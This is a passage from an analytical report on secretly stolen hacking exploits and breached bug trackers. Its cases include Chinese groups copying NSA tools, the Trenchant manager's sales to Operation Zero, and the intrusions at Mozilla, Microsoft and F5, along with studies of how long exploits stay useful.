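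## Thefts that stayed secret: copied NSA tools and the Trenchant sales

The Shadow Brokers, WikiLeaks and Phineas Fisher all publicized what they had. A thief who wants to use or sell exploits has good reason to keep the theft secret, because the software's maker can start work on a patch once people know about it. Researchers still discovered two secret thefts by comparing Chinese hacking tools with the NSA's, and the FBI uncovered another at the exploit contractor Trenchant.

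### Buckeye's copy of an NSA backdoor

On 31 March 2016, hackers attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of DoublePulsar, the NSA backdoor that the Shadow Brokers did not publish until April 2017. An hour later they attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec's *Buckeye* identifies the attackers as the espionage group Buckeye, also known as APT3, which had used one of Hacking Team's Flash exploits against the US government in 2015. CBS News noted that Symantec does not name countries in its reports, but others link the group to China.

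Buckeye installed the backdoor with its own tool, which Symantec calls Bemstour. The tool combined two Windows flaws, both zero-days at the time. The NSA's exploits EternalRomance and EternalSynergy also used the first flaw. The second revealed the target computer's memory layout, which an attacker needed to exploit the first. The NSA's exploits got this information in other ways, so Buckeye had apparently found the second flaw itself. Microsoft did not patch it until March 2019, six months after Symantec reported it.

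Symantec favors the explanation that Buckeye recorded the network traffic from an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from it. An exploit like EternalRomance works by sending messages to the target, so anyone who records the target's traffic captures the messages but not the program that produced them. They must then work out what each message does.

Bemstour appears to be the result of such work, and Buckeye apparently used a flaw of its own to fill a gap in what it had captured. The group also never used FuzzBunch, the program from which NSA operators launched their exploits. A thief who had broken into an NSA server, or had help from an insider, would probably have taken FuzzBunch as well. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since Buckeye may have had the program and preferred its own. Symantec considered a poorly secured server or a rogue insider possible but less likely.

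Buckeye's copy of DoublePulsar was newer than the one the Shadow Brokers released. It worked on later versions of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise, which Symantec thought the tool's original developers might have written. Buckeye and the Shadow Brokers therefore probably got the tool from different sources, which would mean the NSA lost control of it at least twice.

Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News that he had never seen a case like it and was surprised the hackers had used the tools for two years "without anyone noticing". Buckeye's other known activity stopped in mid-2017, and American prosecutors charged three alleged members that November. But someone kept using Bemstour until at least September 2018, and Symantec found a version built in March 2019, 11 days after Microsoft patched Buckeye's own flaw. Either the group had survived or it had passed the tools on.

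### Jian, an exploit with the wrong author

In early 2017 the defence company Lockheed Martin caught hackers using an unknown Windows exploit, probably against an American target, and reported it to Microsoft. The exploit gave full control of a computer to an intruder who had already got into it by other means. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March and attributed the exploit to a Chinese group, APT31. Four years later, *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) showed that APT31 had copied the exploit from the NSA.

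Itkin and Cohen, of the security company Check Point, were studying the habits of exploit writers. They noticed that Jian, their name for APT31's exploit, contained an unusually elaborate table for adjusting to different versions of Windows. They searched for other files with the same table and found two, both NSA tools in a set of files dating from 2013 that the Shadow Brokers released in April 2017. One of them, EpMe, exploited the same flaw as Jian.

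Besides the table, both exploits used the same arbitrary values, including a meaningless pair of characters as the name of a fake printer driver. Changing these values didn't affect how the exploit worked, so two programmers working separately were very unlikely to pick the same ones. Itkin and Cohen also looked for a third author whom both could have copied, but found none.

Mistakes in Jian show that APT31 copied it from the NSA's EpMe. Jian contains code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. That code had a purpose in EpMe, which shared a component with a second exploit, EpMo, that did work on Windows 2000. APT31's programmers also started to renumber the service packs, Microsoft's bundles of Windows updates, according to their own custom but stopped partway, apparently for fear of breaking code they did not fully understand. As a result, zero stood for both a valid service pack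 and an error. They also left in a debugging message about an "overflow", a type of error unrelated to this flaw.

The dates are slightly less certain because they come from timestamps in the files, which programmers can falsify. The timestamps indicate that APT31 built the exploit in October 2014 and packaged it in May 2015. Even if they are all false, APT31 cannot have copied the tool from the public release, because Lockheed Martin caught the exploit before it was patched, and the patch came out a month before the Shadow Brokers published EpMe.

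Itkin and Cohen believe that APT31 had the NSA's actual files, in separate versions for 32-bit and 64-bit Windows, so recorded network traffic probably does not explain this case. Jian runs only on 64-bit machines, but it contains settings for a 32-bit version that match the NSA's. They suggest that APT31 found the files during an NSA attack on a Chinese target, found them on a third party's network that APT31 was also watching, or broke into a server the NSA used for its attacks.

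The simplest explanation seems to be that APT31 captured the exploit during an NSA attack, since an operator has to put this kind of exploit on the victim's computer to use it. One small difficulty is that APT31 had both versions, and any one computer needs only one. APT31 might have collected them from different machines, or the NSA's software might have carried both. The public evidence does not rule out a break-in.

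Both cases expose a weakness in the "nobody but us" argument for keeping flaws secret. Even if an agency guards its storage perfectly, using an exploit can give a copy to any target capable of catching it. The risk grows with the target's skill, and the targets intelligence agencies most want to reach tend to be skilled. Organisations that hold flaws only to fix them do not face this risk.

Copying can also be mistaken for independent discovery. Until 2021, anyone measuring how often two parties find the same flaw could have counted this one as found separately by the NSA and APT31.

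### A general manager with a portable drive

Trenchant sells exploits to the United States and its closest intelligence allies. The company's general manager took exploits from storage, so Trenchant lost them without a customer having to use them. The American defence contractor L3Harris created Trenchant in 2018 by combining two firms it had bought, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. Azimuth had made the tool the FBI used to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone in 2016.

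Peter Williams, the Australian who stole from Trenchant, had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the NSA, before he joined one of the two firms in 2016. He had "super user" access to the network where Trenchant kept its code, according to court papers cited in Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. He could see all the data on the network and the logs of everyone's activity, which made him the person best placed to notice a theft.

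The network was air-gapped, meaning it had no connection to the internet. According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, Williams got around this by copying code to a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney and moving it to a personal computer. There he removed anything that pointed to himself or Trenchant, then sent the code to the buyer.

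In its charging document, *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), the US Department of Justice accused Williams of stealing seven trade secrets between April 2022 and June 2025 and sending an eighth to a Russian buyer that summer. The department did not name the buyer, but the US Treasury later identified it as Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg that publicly advertises for zero-days and lists the Russian government among its customers.

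Williams first approached Operation Zero in April 2022 under the name John Taylor. It isn't clear whether the broker ever knew who he was. He signed a separate contract for each item, and three of the prices are public.

| Item | Contract | Price | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2022 | About $240,000 | More if it worked and for later updates |
| 2 | December 2023 | $2 million | Not public |
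| 8 | June 2025 | $500,000 | $300,000 first, then two payments of $100,000 |

The eight contracts promised Williams more than $4 million, which leaves an average of about $250,000 for each of the other five. He received about $1.3 million. Operation Zero held back part of the money in case a patch disabled the exploit, as Hacking Team had done by paying its Flash supplier in instalments. One contract also paid Williams $10,000 a month for at least three months of support. He therefore stood to lose money if the software makers found out about the flaws.

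Prosecutors have never said publicly which software the eight items attacked. Judging by its price of $2 million, Item 2 may well have been a mobile phone exploit. According to the court papers, that price was consistent with a bounty Operation Zero advertised in September 2023, the same month it announced that it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for certain mobile phone exploits.

### The inquiry he oversaw

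Williams became general manager in October 2024. The same month, the FBI told Trenchant that some of its products had reached a foreign broker. The company confirmed that an unauthorised seller outside the United States was offering a component of one of its tools. It opened an internal inquiry and put Williams in charge of the person conducting it.

The inquiry concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network, although a former employee had once improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. Trenchant gave these findings to the FBI in November, and the FBI continued its own investigation.

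In February 2025 Williams told a developer by video call that Trenchant suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. The company later fired him. The developer learned from colleagues that Trenchant suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits, but he told TechCrunch that he had worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to Chrome exploits. Prosecutors said that Williams let a subordinate take the blame for what Williams had done. It is not established that Williams deliberately steered suspicion towards the developer.

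Williams discovered that a broker in South Korea was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. He still sold the Russians at least one more tool. In June 2025 he signed the contract for Item 8 and sent the code, although he knew the FBI was investigating. Days later, on 2 July, he voluntarily met FBI agents. He told them the most likely thief was someone with access to the secure network who had copied the code to a phone or an external drive, as he had done himself.

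At a second interview, on 6 August, the agents confronted him with receipts for his cryptocurrency payments, his contracts with the broker and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed.

All of that evidence concerned the sales. Operation Zero had to offer the code to someone to make money from it, and doing so seems to have exposed the theft, though the FBI has not said publicly how it found out. Trenchant's security system raised no alert in three years. The air gap kept outsiders out, as it had at the CIA's hacking unit, but at both places an insider with administrator privileges could carry the files out.

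An inquiry run by someone outside Trenchant's management might have looked at Williams sooner, because he was one of the few people who could have taken the code without setting off an alert. But Trenchant and its parent company, L3Harris, met with the FBI in November 2024, and the FBI still took nine months to confront him.

### What the theft cost

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025. On 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison; prosecutors had wanted nine years. Joshua Schulte got 40 years for giving the CIA's tools to WikiLeaks, largely because he faced different charges. Schulte had leaked classified government files, while prosecutors charged Williams only with stealing trade secrets, and Williams's lawyer argued that Trenchant's exploits were commercial products.

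The lawyer also said there was no evidence that Williams knew or intended that the Russian government would get the tools. It is hard to believe that a former intelligence employee didn't know, since the broker he dealt with openly advertised such customers. Still, it is difficult to prove what a seller knew about a broker's customers, and the trade-secrets charges required only that Williams meant to sell to someone in Russia.

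The official estimate of the loss is weaker than it sounds because it came from Williams himself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the loss at $35 million, which Williams had admitted. In the August interview at which he confessed, he estimated that Items 1 and 3 alone were worth about that much. Prosecutors then asked the court to make him repay that amount.

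In May 2026 the court ordered Williams to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris, Zero Day reported, on top of the $1.3 million he already owed under his plea agreement. The companies submitted their evidence under seal, and the court cancelled a closed hearing on it, so outsiders cannot tell how the court arrived at $10 million. Even $10 million is more than seven times what Williams received, so a thief can find a sale worthwhile at a price far below the owner's loss.

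These sums don't measure harm to people whose devices were hacked. Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia or another buyer access to "millions of computers and devices", but they did not publicly identify a victim. Williams maintained that he had sold only the products least likely to do harm. The intelligence agencies and the companies submitted statements about the damage, and the court has sealed those too.

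Williams's motive was money. Although he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the period of the thefts, prosecutors said he wanted a more luxurious life. His family described depression, burnout and the strain of being the only earner, but he acknowledged that his mental state had not caused the crimes. Unlike Schulte, he had just been promoted and had no known grudge against his employer, so a company that watched only for disgruntled staff would have missed him.

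On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. It said the broker had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026). The Treasury did not name that user. The sanctions also cover Oleg Kucherov, whom the Treasury accused of assisting Zelenyuk. Kucherov is a suspected member of Trickbot, a gang behind ransomware attacks on American hospitals.

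OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, blocked these people's property and barred transactions with them. The sanctions may deter some customers and suppliers, but it's doubtful how much they will hamper a Russian broker that pays in cryptocurrency. Zelenyuk had already set up a company in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to get round earlier sanctions on Russian banks, according to *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates*, a State Department statement reprinted by Scoop.

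### Coruna and its three users

A week after the sentencing, Google described an iPhone exploit kit that had passed between several parties. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) reports that the kit contained 23 exploits, arranged in five complete exploit chains. Together they covered iPhones running any version of iOS from 13.0 (September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023). When a phone opened an infected web page, the kit identified the phone's model and software and chose suitable exploits.

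Google saw three groups use it during 2025.

| Seen | User | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of a surveillance vendor | A few chosen people |
| Summer | UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users visiting hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of year | UNC6691, criminals operating from China | Anyone who opened one of many fake finance websites on an iPhone |

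The Chinese criminals had attached their own software to the exploits. It searched phones for bank details and for the phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets, and it could steal from 18 wallet apps. Its log messages were in Chinese, whereas the notes in the exploits were in native English. The criminals once put a debugging version of the kit online by mistake, with the developers' internal names still in it. Those names showed Google that the developers probably called the kit Coruna.

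Google says it is unclear how the kit spread, but that its movements suggest an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits. A skilled group could also have copied parts of the kit during an attack, as Buckeye did with the NSA's traffic, because a web-based exploit has to reach the victim's phone. The criminals are less likely to have got it this way, because they had a debugging version, which an attacker would not normally send to a target. They, or whoever supplied them, probably got the kit from someone close to its developers.

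The exploits were already old by then. Apple had fixed the newest browser flaw in January 2024, 13 months before Google first saw the kit, so an iPhone with current software was safe from it throughout 2025. Apple knew of attacks using the flaw when it released the fix, so the flaw had been a zero-day. Coruna still gave criminals a way into the phones of people who had not updated.

### The reported link to Trenchant

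After Google's report, press coverage connected Coruna with Trenchant. Google does not mention Trenchant, Williams or Operation Zero, or name the surveillance vendor whose customer used the kit first. The link involves two separate inferences: that Trenchant developed at least part of Coruna, and that Williams's sales put it into circulation.

Public facts make the first inference plausible. Trenchant employed English-speaking specialists in iPhone exploits, and it was one of the few companies that could have produced something as sophisticated as Coruna. But other companies could have produced it too. Trenchant's customers were a handful of allied governments, so it isn't an obvious match for Google's "surveillance vendor", although the term is loose enough to include it.

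The second inference rests mostly on timing and geography. Williams sold to a Russian broker, and a suspected Russian group later used Coruna. He signed the $2 million contract for Item 2 in December 2023, when the newest browser flaw in the kit was still unpatched and the broker was paying high prices for phone exploits. The Treasury says the broker resold some of his tools. If the broker also dealt with criminals, as the sanctions on a suspected Trickbot member suggest, Coruna's later appearance on scam websites would be less surprising.

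The eight components Williams admitted selling could have included all 23 exploits in Coruna, because Trenchant sold tools with several parts as well as single components, and one item might have held many exploits. Williams's link to Coruna is uncertain mainly because nobody outside the case knows whether any of the eight attacked iPhones. Coruna could have come from Trenchant by some other route, or Williams's tools could have nothing to do with it.

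Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that were also used in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that Kaspersky uncovered in 2023. This overlap is weak evidence of a common author, because several developers can find or buy the same flaw, or write an exploit after others have described it.

Trenchant could settle the first question by comparing Coruna with its own code, and the FBI could presumably do the same. Neither has published a comparison. For now, the link between Williams's thefts and the Coruna attacks is a reasonable but unproven hypothesis.

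### Second-hand exploits

There is evidence for a resale market even without that link. Williams saw that a South Korean broker had his code, and the Treasury reported at least one resale by Operation Zero. Two weeks after its Coruna report, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that several groups had adopted an iPhone exploit chain called DarkSword.

Coruna's three users also behaved as expected if exploits become less exclusive with each sale. A government that has paid for a secret exploit tends to use it sparingly, because every attack gives someone a chance to discover it. Once other people have the exploit or a patch is out, there is little secrecy left to protect. A criminal who gets it cheaply does best by attacking as many phones as possible before their owners update. The people at risk therefore shift from a few espionage targets to anyone with an old phone.

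Resale makes stolen exploits harder to contain. Williams could not have recalled his code after seeing it in South Korea. Google warned that several groups now have Coruna's more advanced techniques for getting past Apple's protections, and can combine them with newly found flaws. These groups would still know the techniques even if all 23 exploits were patched.

### How the silent thefts came to light

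Both discoveries about the NSA's tools depended on the Shadow Brokers' 2017 release. Symantec could recognise DoublePulsar in Buckeye's attacks because the original was public, and Itkin and Cohen found EpMe by searching the published files. Without the release, researchers would probably still think Jian was a Chinese invention. They have no comparable set of originals from most other holders of exploits, including Trenchant, so they could not identify copies of those exploits the same way.

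Discovery was slow even with this help. Symantec published its findings three years after Buckeye's first known attack, and Itkin and Cohen published theirs more than six years after APT31 apparently built its copy. Trenchant learned of its loss after two and a half years, and only because someone else told it. The NSA may have discovered its losses sooner and not announced them, since it has no obligation to do so.

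Comparing code can show that one group copied another's tool and roughly when, but seldom how the copier got the original. The Trenchant prosecution identified the thief and detailed his method and prices. But prosecutors had to protect the stolen secrets, and the public still does not know what he sold or who used it.

That secrecy also affects people who use the software. The NSA warned Microsoft after losing EternalBlue, but the Justice Department's announcement of Williams's sentence does not mention any warning to the makers of the software targeted by the tools he sold. They may have received one privately. If they did not, the flaws could have stayed unpatched even after October 2024, when the FBI and Trenchant knew that a foreign broker had some of the code.

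Each of these thieves did something that exposed the theft. Buckeye and APT31 used their copies against targets whose defenders kept samples, and Williams sold exploits to a broker who resold them. A spy who rarely used a stolen exploit and never passed it on might leave nothing for researchers or prosecutors to find, so the true number of thefts may be higher than the number known.

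## Break-ins at defenders: stolen lists of bugs awaiting a fix

A software maker's bug tracker is in effect a stockpile of vulnerabilities, whatever its purpose. Between 2013 and 2025, intruders accessed lists of unfixed flaws at Microsoft, Mozilla and the network equipment maker F5, and stole testing tools from the security company FireEye. In 2022, an employee of the bug-reporting service HackerOne misused reports that researchers had submitted through it.

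Before engineers confirm a serious flaw in a bug tracker, they rule out false alarms, reproduce the fault, rate its severity and note whether a fix exists. A thief who steals the list can sort it by severity and start with the most serious flaws. A thief can do the same with the findings that AI developers hold.

Unlike an agency with a stockpile, the owner of a bug tracker is also trying to make every entry worthless by fixing the bugs. But this can be slow. Microsoft once took nine months to fix a flaw in Word, according to Fortune's *It Took Microsoft Nine Months to Fix That Word Bug* (2017).

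### What the intruder read at Mozilla

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, lets the public see most of its bug tracker, Bugzilla, but restricts security-sensitive entries to privileged users. On 4 September 2015, it announced in *Improving Security for Bugzilla* that somebody had stolen restricted information and probably used it to attack Firefox users.

The intruder had the password of a privileged user, who had apparently reused it on another website that was breached. The first confirmed access was in September 2014, but there were signs that the intruder had gained access a year earlier. Bugzilla's logs recorded which entries the intruder opened and when, so Mozilla could compare the date each bug was viewed with the date it was fixed.

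| Restricted entries the intruder opened | Number |
|---|---|
| Restricted for reasons other than security | 110 |
| Minor security flaws | 22 |
| Severe flaws already fixed in the released Firefox | 43 |
| Severe flaws fixed less than 7 days later | 2 |
| Severe flaws fixed 7 to 36 days later | 5 |
| Severe flaws fixed 131, 157 and 335 days later | 3 |

Of the 185 entries, only ten described severe flaws that attackers could still exploit in an up-to-date browser. Mozilla thought the 43 severe flaws it had already fixed were probably useless for attacking Firefox users, but this was true only of users who had installed the fixes.

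Somebody used one of the ten flaws in at least one attack, which collected private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. Mozilla patched the flaw on 6 August 2015, within 36 days of the intruder's visit. Another attacker could have discovered it independently, but Mozilla's explanation, that the attacker used information from the break-in, is more likely. According to the logs, the intruder had read about the flaw while it was still open.

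Mozilla had no sign that anyone had exploited the other nine flaws, one of which the intruder had 335 days to use. That doesn't rule out exploitation, because a spy who used a flaw against a few people might have escaped Mozilla's notice.

Mozilla closed the compromised account, hired an outside firm to investigate, and required all privileged users to change their passwords and use two-factor authentication. It also reduced how many people could see restricted entries and how much each person could see. The Firefox version released on 27 August fixed the last of the flaws, so users could protect themselves by updating when Mozilla disclosed the break-in eight days later.

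### The database Microsoft did not mention

In early 2013 a skilled hacking group broke into several large technology companies, including Apple, Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft. The group used a flaw in Java to infect employees' Macs and moved from there into the company networks. In Microsoft's statement at the time, *Recent Cyberattacks*, Thomlinson (2013) said that the company had found malicious software on "a small number of computers" and had no evidence that customer data was affected.

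The statement left out that the group had also got into the database in which Microsoft tracked unfixed flaws in Windows and its other products. Reuters revealed this four years later in *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013* (Menn, 2017), which was based on separate interviews with five former employees. Microsoft declined to discuss the break-in, but the accounts are fairly strong evidence that it happened, since two current employees defended the company's assessment of the damage. It is not public how long the intruders had access or how many flaws they saw.

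The former employees said little more than a password had protected the database. After the break-in, Microsoft cut the database off from the main corporate network and required a second form of authentication. The former employees believed Microsoft had fixed the flaws within months.

Microsoft also tried to find out whether anyone had used the stolen information. Its staff compared the dates of later attacks on other organisations with the dates when Microsoft added the flaws to the database and patched them. According to the former employees, the study found that attackers had used flaws from the database but could have learned about them elsewhere. This finding helped Microsoft justify its decision not to tell the public.

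Three of the five thought the study had too little data. To judge when attacks on a flaw had started, Microsoft relied on the automatic reports that Windows sends when a program crashes. A well-made exploit usually doesn't crash anything, and computers with sensitive government information are the least likely to send such reports. The study was therefore likely to miss the attacks that a skilled group would make with a stolen list. This makes the study weak evidence that nobody misused the database, though it doesn't show that anyone did.

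Microsoft stayed silent about the theft of a list of unfixed bugs long after patches were ready. Silence before then is somewhat defensible, since customers can do little about a flaw they cannot fix. When Microsoft's president complained in May 2017 that exploits held by governments had leaked, the public still did not know about the theft from Microsoft.

### F5's undisclosed flaws

F5's BIG-IP products direct traffic on large networks and control access to the applications on them. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 15 October, disclosed that state-backed hackers had maintained "long-term, persistent access" to the systems on which the company develops BIG-IP. The hackers took parts of the source code, information about flaws F5 was still working on, and technical details about the networks of a small percentage of its customers.

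F5 did not say when the break-in began, but people it had briefed told Bloomberg that it was in late 2023, in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2025). The hackers reportedly got in through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet against the advice F5 gives its customers. They then did almost nothing for more than a year, apparently waiting for logs of the break-in to be deleted, as many companies delete logs after about that long. The story attributes the break-in to Chinese state hackers, but a Chinese official called the accusation groundless.

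If this account is right, the hackers had access for nearly two years, and F5 may have no record of what they did at the start. F5 based its own assurances on what it calls the "available logs". Mozilla could count the entries its intruder had opened, but F5 has not published a similar count.

F5 discovered the hackers on 9 August and told its customers 67 days later. The US Department of Justice had approved the delay on 12 September. When it announced the breach, F5 had patches ready for the high-severity flaws the hackers had read about. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies a week to update. In F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), the company's security chief reported 24,000 downloads of the new versions in that week and no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws.

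The delay kept other attackers from learning that BIG-IP had serious unfixed flaws. It also gave customers no reason to watch their devices more closely when the hackers might have realised that F5 had noticed them and that the flaws would soon be useless. The Stack questioned why F5 waited until October to replace its security keys. On balance, waiting for patches seems defensible, mainly because customers could then act on the news at once.

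F5 originally rated CVE-2025-53521, one of the flaws it patched that October, as a fault that could only put a device out of action. In March 2026 it raised the rating to critical because attackers were using the flaw to run their own code, SecurityWeek reported in *F5 BIG-IP DoS Flaw Upgraded to Critical RCE*.

Beazley Security inferred in *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* that attackers had used the data stolen from F5. That is possible, but anyone could have found the flaw by studying the patch, which had been public for five months. No published evidence shows which explanation is correct.

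Customers who had installed the October versions already had the fix. Others may have put it off because the fault sounded like a nuisance. The mistake also matters for judging a stolen tracker, since its severity ratings are only the engineers' best guesses. A thief who spends more time on one entry may find that the bug is much more useful than the engineers thought.

In September 2026 attackers exploited another BIG-IP flaw before F5 had a patch. More than 15,000 installations of the affected component were reachable from the internet (Constantin, *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM*, 2026), but only those with a particular login configuration were vulnerable. The public notices did not identify the attackers (The Hacker News, *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE*, 2026), and nothing public connects them with the theft. Stolen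 source code could still help someone find such a flaw, even if F5 patched every bug on the stolen list.

### FireEye's countermeasures

FireEye lost hacking tools, not a list of unfixed bugs. The tools belonged to its red team, specialists whom customers hire to attack their networks as a real intruder would. FireEye's chief executive told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (Mandia, 2021) that the company's security staff noticed in late November 2020 that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. They asked the employee and learned that the employee had not registered it.

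FireEye concluded that the intruder worked for a foreign intelligence service. According to company filings reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2020), the intruder mainly sought information about certain government customers. The investigation uncovered a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by SolarWinds. The same campaign had broken into other organisations through this backdoor since the spring. FireEye did not say when its own break-in began.

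The tools contained no zero-day exploits. FireEye (2020) described them as a mixture of simple scripts, larger attack programs and public tools that it had altered to escape basic detection. Its red team had already released many of them. FireEye did not expect the theft to improve the attacker's abilities much, which is plausible because the group was already able to tamper with another company's software updates.

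On 8 December, about two weeks after the first alert, FireEye announced the theft and published more than 300 countermeasures. Most were detection rules, which let security software recognise a tool by patterns in its files or network traffic. FireEye also listed the known flaws that the tools exploited, so that other organisations could check they had installed the patches. By February it had released more than 500 countermeasures.

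After that, anyone who used the tools risked setting off an alarm on a network that had loaded the rules. CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) said the agency had received no reports of malicious use, and Mandia told Congress the following February that FireEye had still seen none. The countermeasures may have deterred the thief, but a foreign service with better tools of its own may never have planned to use FireEye's.

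FireEye's release was close to the "mitigation packages" that the CIA's inquiry criticised its hacking unit for lacking. FireEye could publish everything more easily because its tools relied on known flaws. The owner of a stolen zero-day can also prepare detection rules, but publishing them before a patch exists could lead other attackers to the flaw.

### Bug reports from HackerOne

Software makers also depend on outsiders who handle reports of unfixed flaws. One of them, HackerOne, passes researchers' reports to its customers and arranges the rewards, known as bounties. In 2022 a HackerOne employee took confidential reports and sent them again to the same customers under the name "rzlr", asking for a bounty. The employee contacted seven customers, according to TechTarget. Vumetric's *Rogue HackerOne employee steals bug reports to sell on the side* (2022) quotes HackerOne as saying that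 the employee was paid for "a handful of disclosures".

The employee had access to the reports from 4 April to 23 June. On 22 June a customer told HackerOne about a suspicious report that matched one the customer already had. Duplicates are common, but this customer doubted this was a coincidence, The Stack reported. HackerOne soon traced the messages to the employee and cut off his or her access.

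The employee could pass off the stolen reports as independent discoveries, since different people can find the same flaw. The known harm was small because the employee sold the reports to the companies that could fix the flaws. The employee could have used the same access to sell them to a broker, and then no customer would have received a duplicate report that might raise suspicion.

### The SharePoint warning

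Microsoft gives security companies in its Active Protections Program (MAPP) details of flaws in its software before it releases the patches, so that their products can block attacks as soon as the flaws become public. Each company that receives these details therefore holds a small list of unpatched flaws.

In May 2025 the Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft released a patch on 8 July. ProPublica reported that Chinese hackers had started attacking SharePoint by 7 July, according to Microsoft's analysis, and were able to get around the patch. The attacks reached dozens of government agencies and companies, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025).

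The timing made people suspect a leak from MAPP. The first attacks came only hours after some members received the details, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. Microsoft investigated, and in July it restricted what it shared with members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, according to a Microsoft spokesman cited in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those countries would include China. Those members now get a general written description instead of demonstration exploit code, according to Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*.

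None of this establishes that a member leaked the flaw. The attackers could have found it themselves, or learned about it from someone who had known since the contest in May. Microsoft's restriction doesn't settle the question, because it would have been a reasonable precaution even if the investigation had found nothing. If the details did come from a Chinese member, that company may have been obeying Chinese law. In that case, better protection against intruders would not have helped, and Microsoft could reduce the risk only by sending members less information.

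### Why the known harm was smaller

Stolen bug lists have caused far less known damage than the NSA's leaked exploits. Investigators have tied one attack to the stolen lists with reasonable confidence, the one on visitors to the Russian news site. After the FireEye theft, a press report quoted in *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) similarly said that the NSA's purpose-built tools were probably more useful than FireEye's.

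Much of the difference in harm is probably due to whether the thieves published what they stole. EternalBlue did most of its harm after the Shadow Brokers published it, whereas the intruders at Microsoft, Mozilla and F5 published nothing. Secret use also leaves less evidence, so the real harm may be greater than the known harm. A thief who published a tracker full of severe unfixed bugs could still cause great damage, though attackers would have to write the exploits first.

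Patching also limited what the thieves could do. Mozilla's engineers were already working through their list, and they fixed seven of the ten open severe flaws within 36 days of the intruder's access, whereas nobody at Microsoft was working on a fix for EternalBlue during the five years in which the NSA used it. A software maker that discovers a theft can also fix the stolen entries first, as F5 appears to have done. An intelligence agency can get a stolen flaw fixed only by telling the maker about it, which means giving up the exploit.

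This protection is weakest while the theft is undiscovered. Mozilla's intruder read new entries for about a year, perhaps two, and F5's hackers reportedly had access for nearly two years. During that time the makers had no reason to fix one bug sooner than another, and the thieves could keep taking new entries as engineers added them.

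## How long a stolen vulnerability stays useful

How long a stolen exploit stays useful depends mainly on how soon the software's maker fixes the flaw. If the stockpile's owner was keeping the flaw secret, the maker will usually fix it only after somebody else finds and reports it. Two studies published in 2017 measured how often that happens, and their best-known figures differ by a factor of two to four.

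### How long secret exploits lasted

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of Rand studied 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They call the group BUSBY and believe its collection resembles what a sophisticated state might hold.

| What had happened to the flaw by 2016 | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Others had found and disclosed it | 75 |
| Still unknown to the public, product still supported | 66 |
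| Still unknown to the public, product no longer updated | 13 |
| Removed when programmers revised the code | 21 |
| Disclosed by BUSBY itself | 8 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

The average lifetime was hard to calculate because many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended. Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, a method from medical research that accounts for patients still alive at the end of a trial. They used it on the 127 exploits with a known starting date and a clear status.

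They estimated that half of such exploits last at least five years. A quarter fail within 18 months, and a quarter last more than nine and a half years. The average of 6.9 years is less certain, because the records were too short to show when the longest-lived exploits would fail. To fill the gap, they assumed that an exploit's risk of discovery stays constant, at a rate of 0.145 per year.

Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software predicted how long an exploit would last, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Seven of the nine exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders became public, after an average of less than a year and a half.

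The study's most quoted result is that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. Ablon and Bogart divided the 14 years into 365-day periods and calculated the share of the stock that became public in each, excluding flaws that were already public. The median was 5.76%, compared with 0.87% for 90-day periods. Over the whole 14 years, with no flaws excluded, 40% became public.

### How often two people report the same flaw

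Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software makers' records. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it. Nearly all the flaws in their sample were of high or critical severity.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
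| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

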